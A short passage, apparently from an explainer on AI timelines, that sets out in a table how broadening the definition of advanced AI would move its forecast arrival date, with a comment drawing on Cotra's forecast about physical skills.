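| Add physical tasks | When AI can also control a robot well enough to cook, clean and carry, and when a good enough robot exists | Later, by an amount that depends on how fast AI can learn to control robots |
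| Require learning ability instead of immediate skill | When AI can pick up an unfamiliar job with a person's training time and help | Earlier if AI learns quickly before anyone has trained it for every task, later if remembering months of experience is the hard part |
| Replace the typical adult with the best person at each task | When one system can do what no individual has ever been able to do | Later, unless AI that can do its own research makes the last steps very quick |

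The second change is the hardest to predict, and Cotra's forecast suggests it is connected to the first. If AI becomes able to learn from far less data, as she expects, physical skills could follow soon after, and adding them to the definition would delay the date by much less than today's clumsy robots would lead one to expect.
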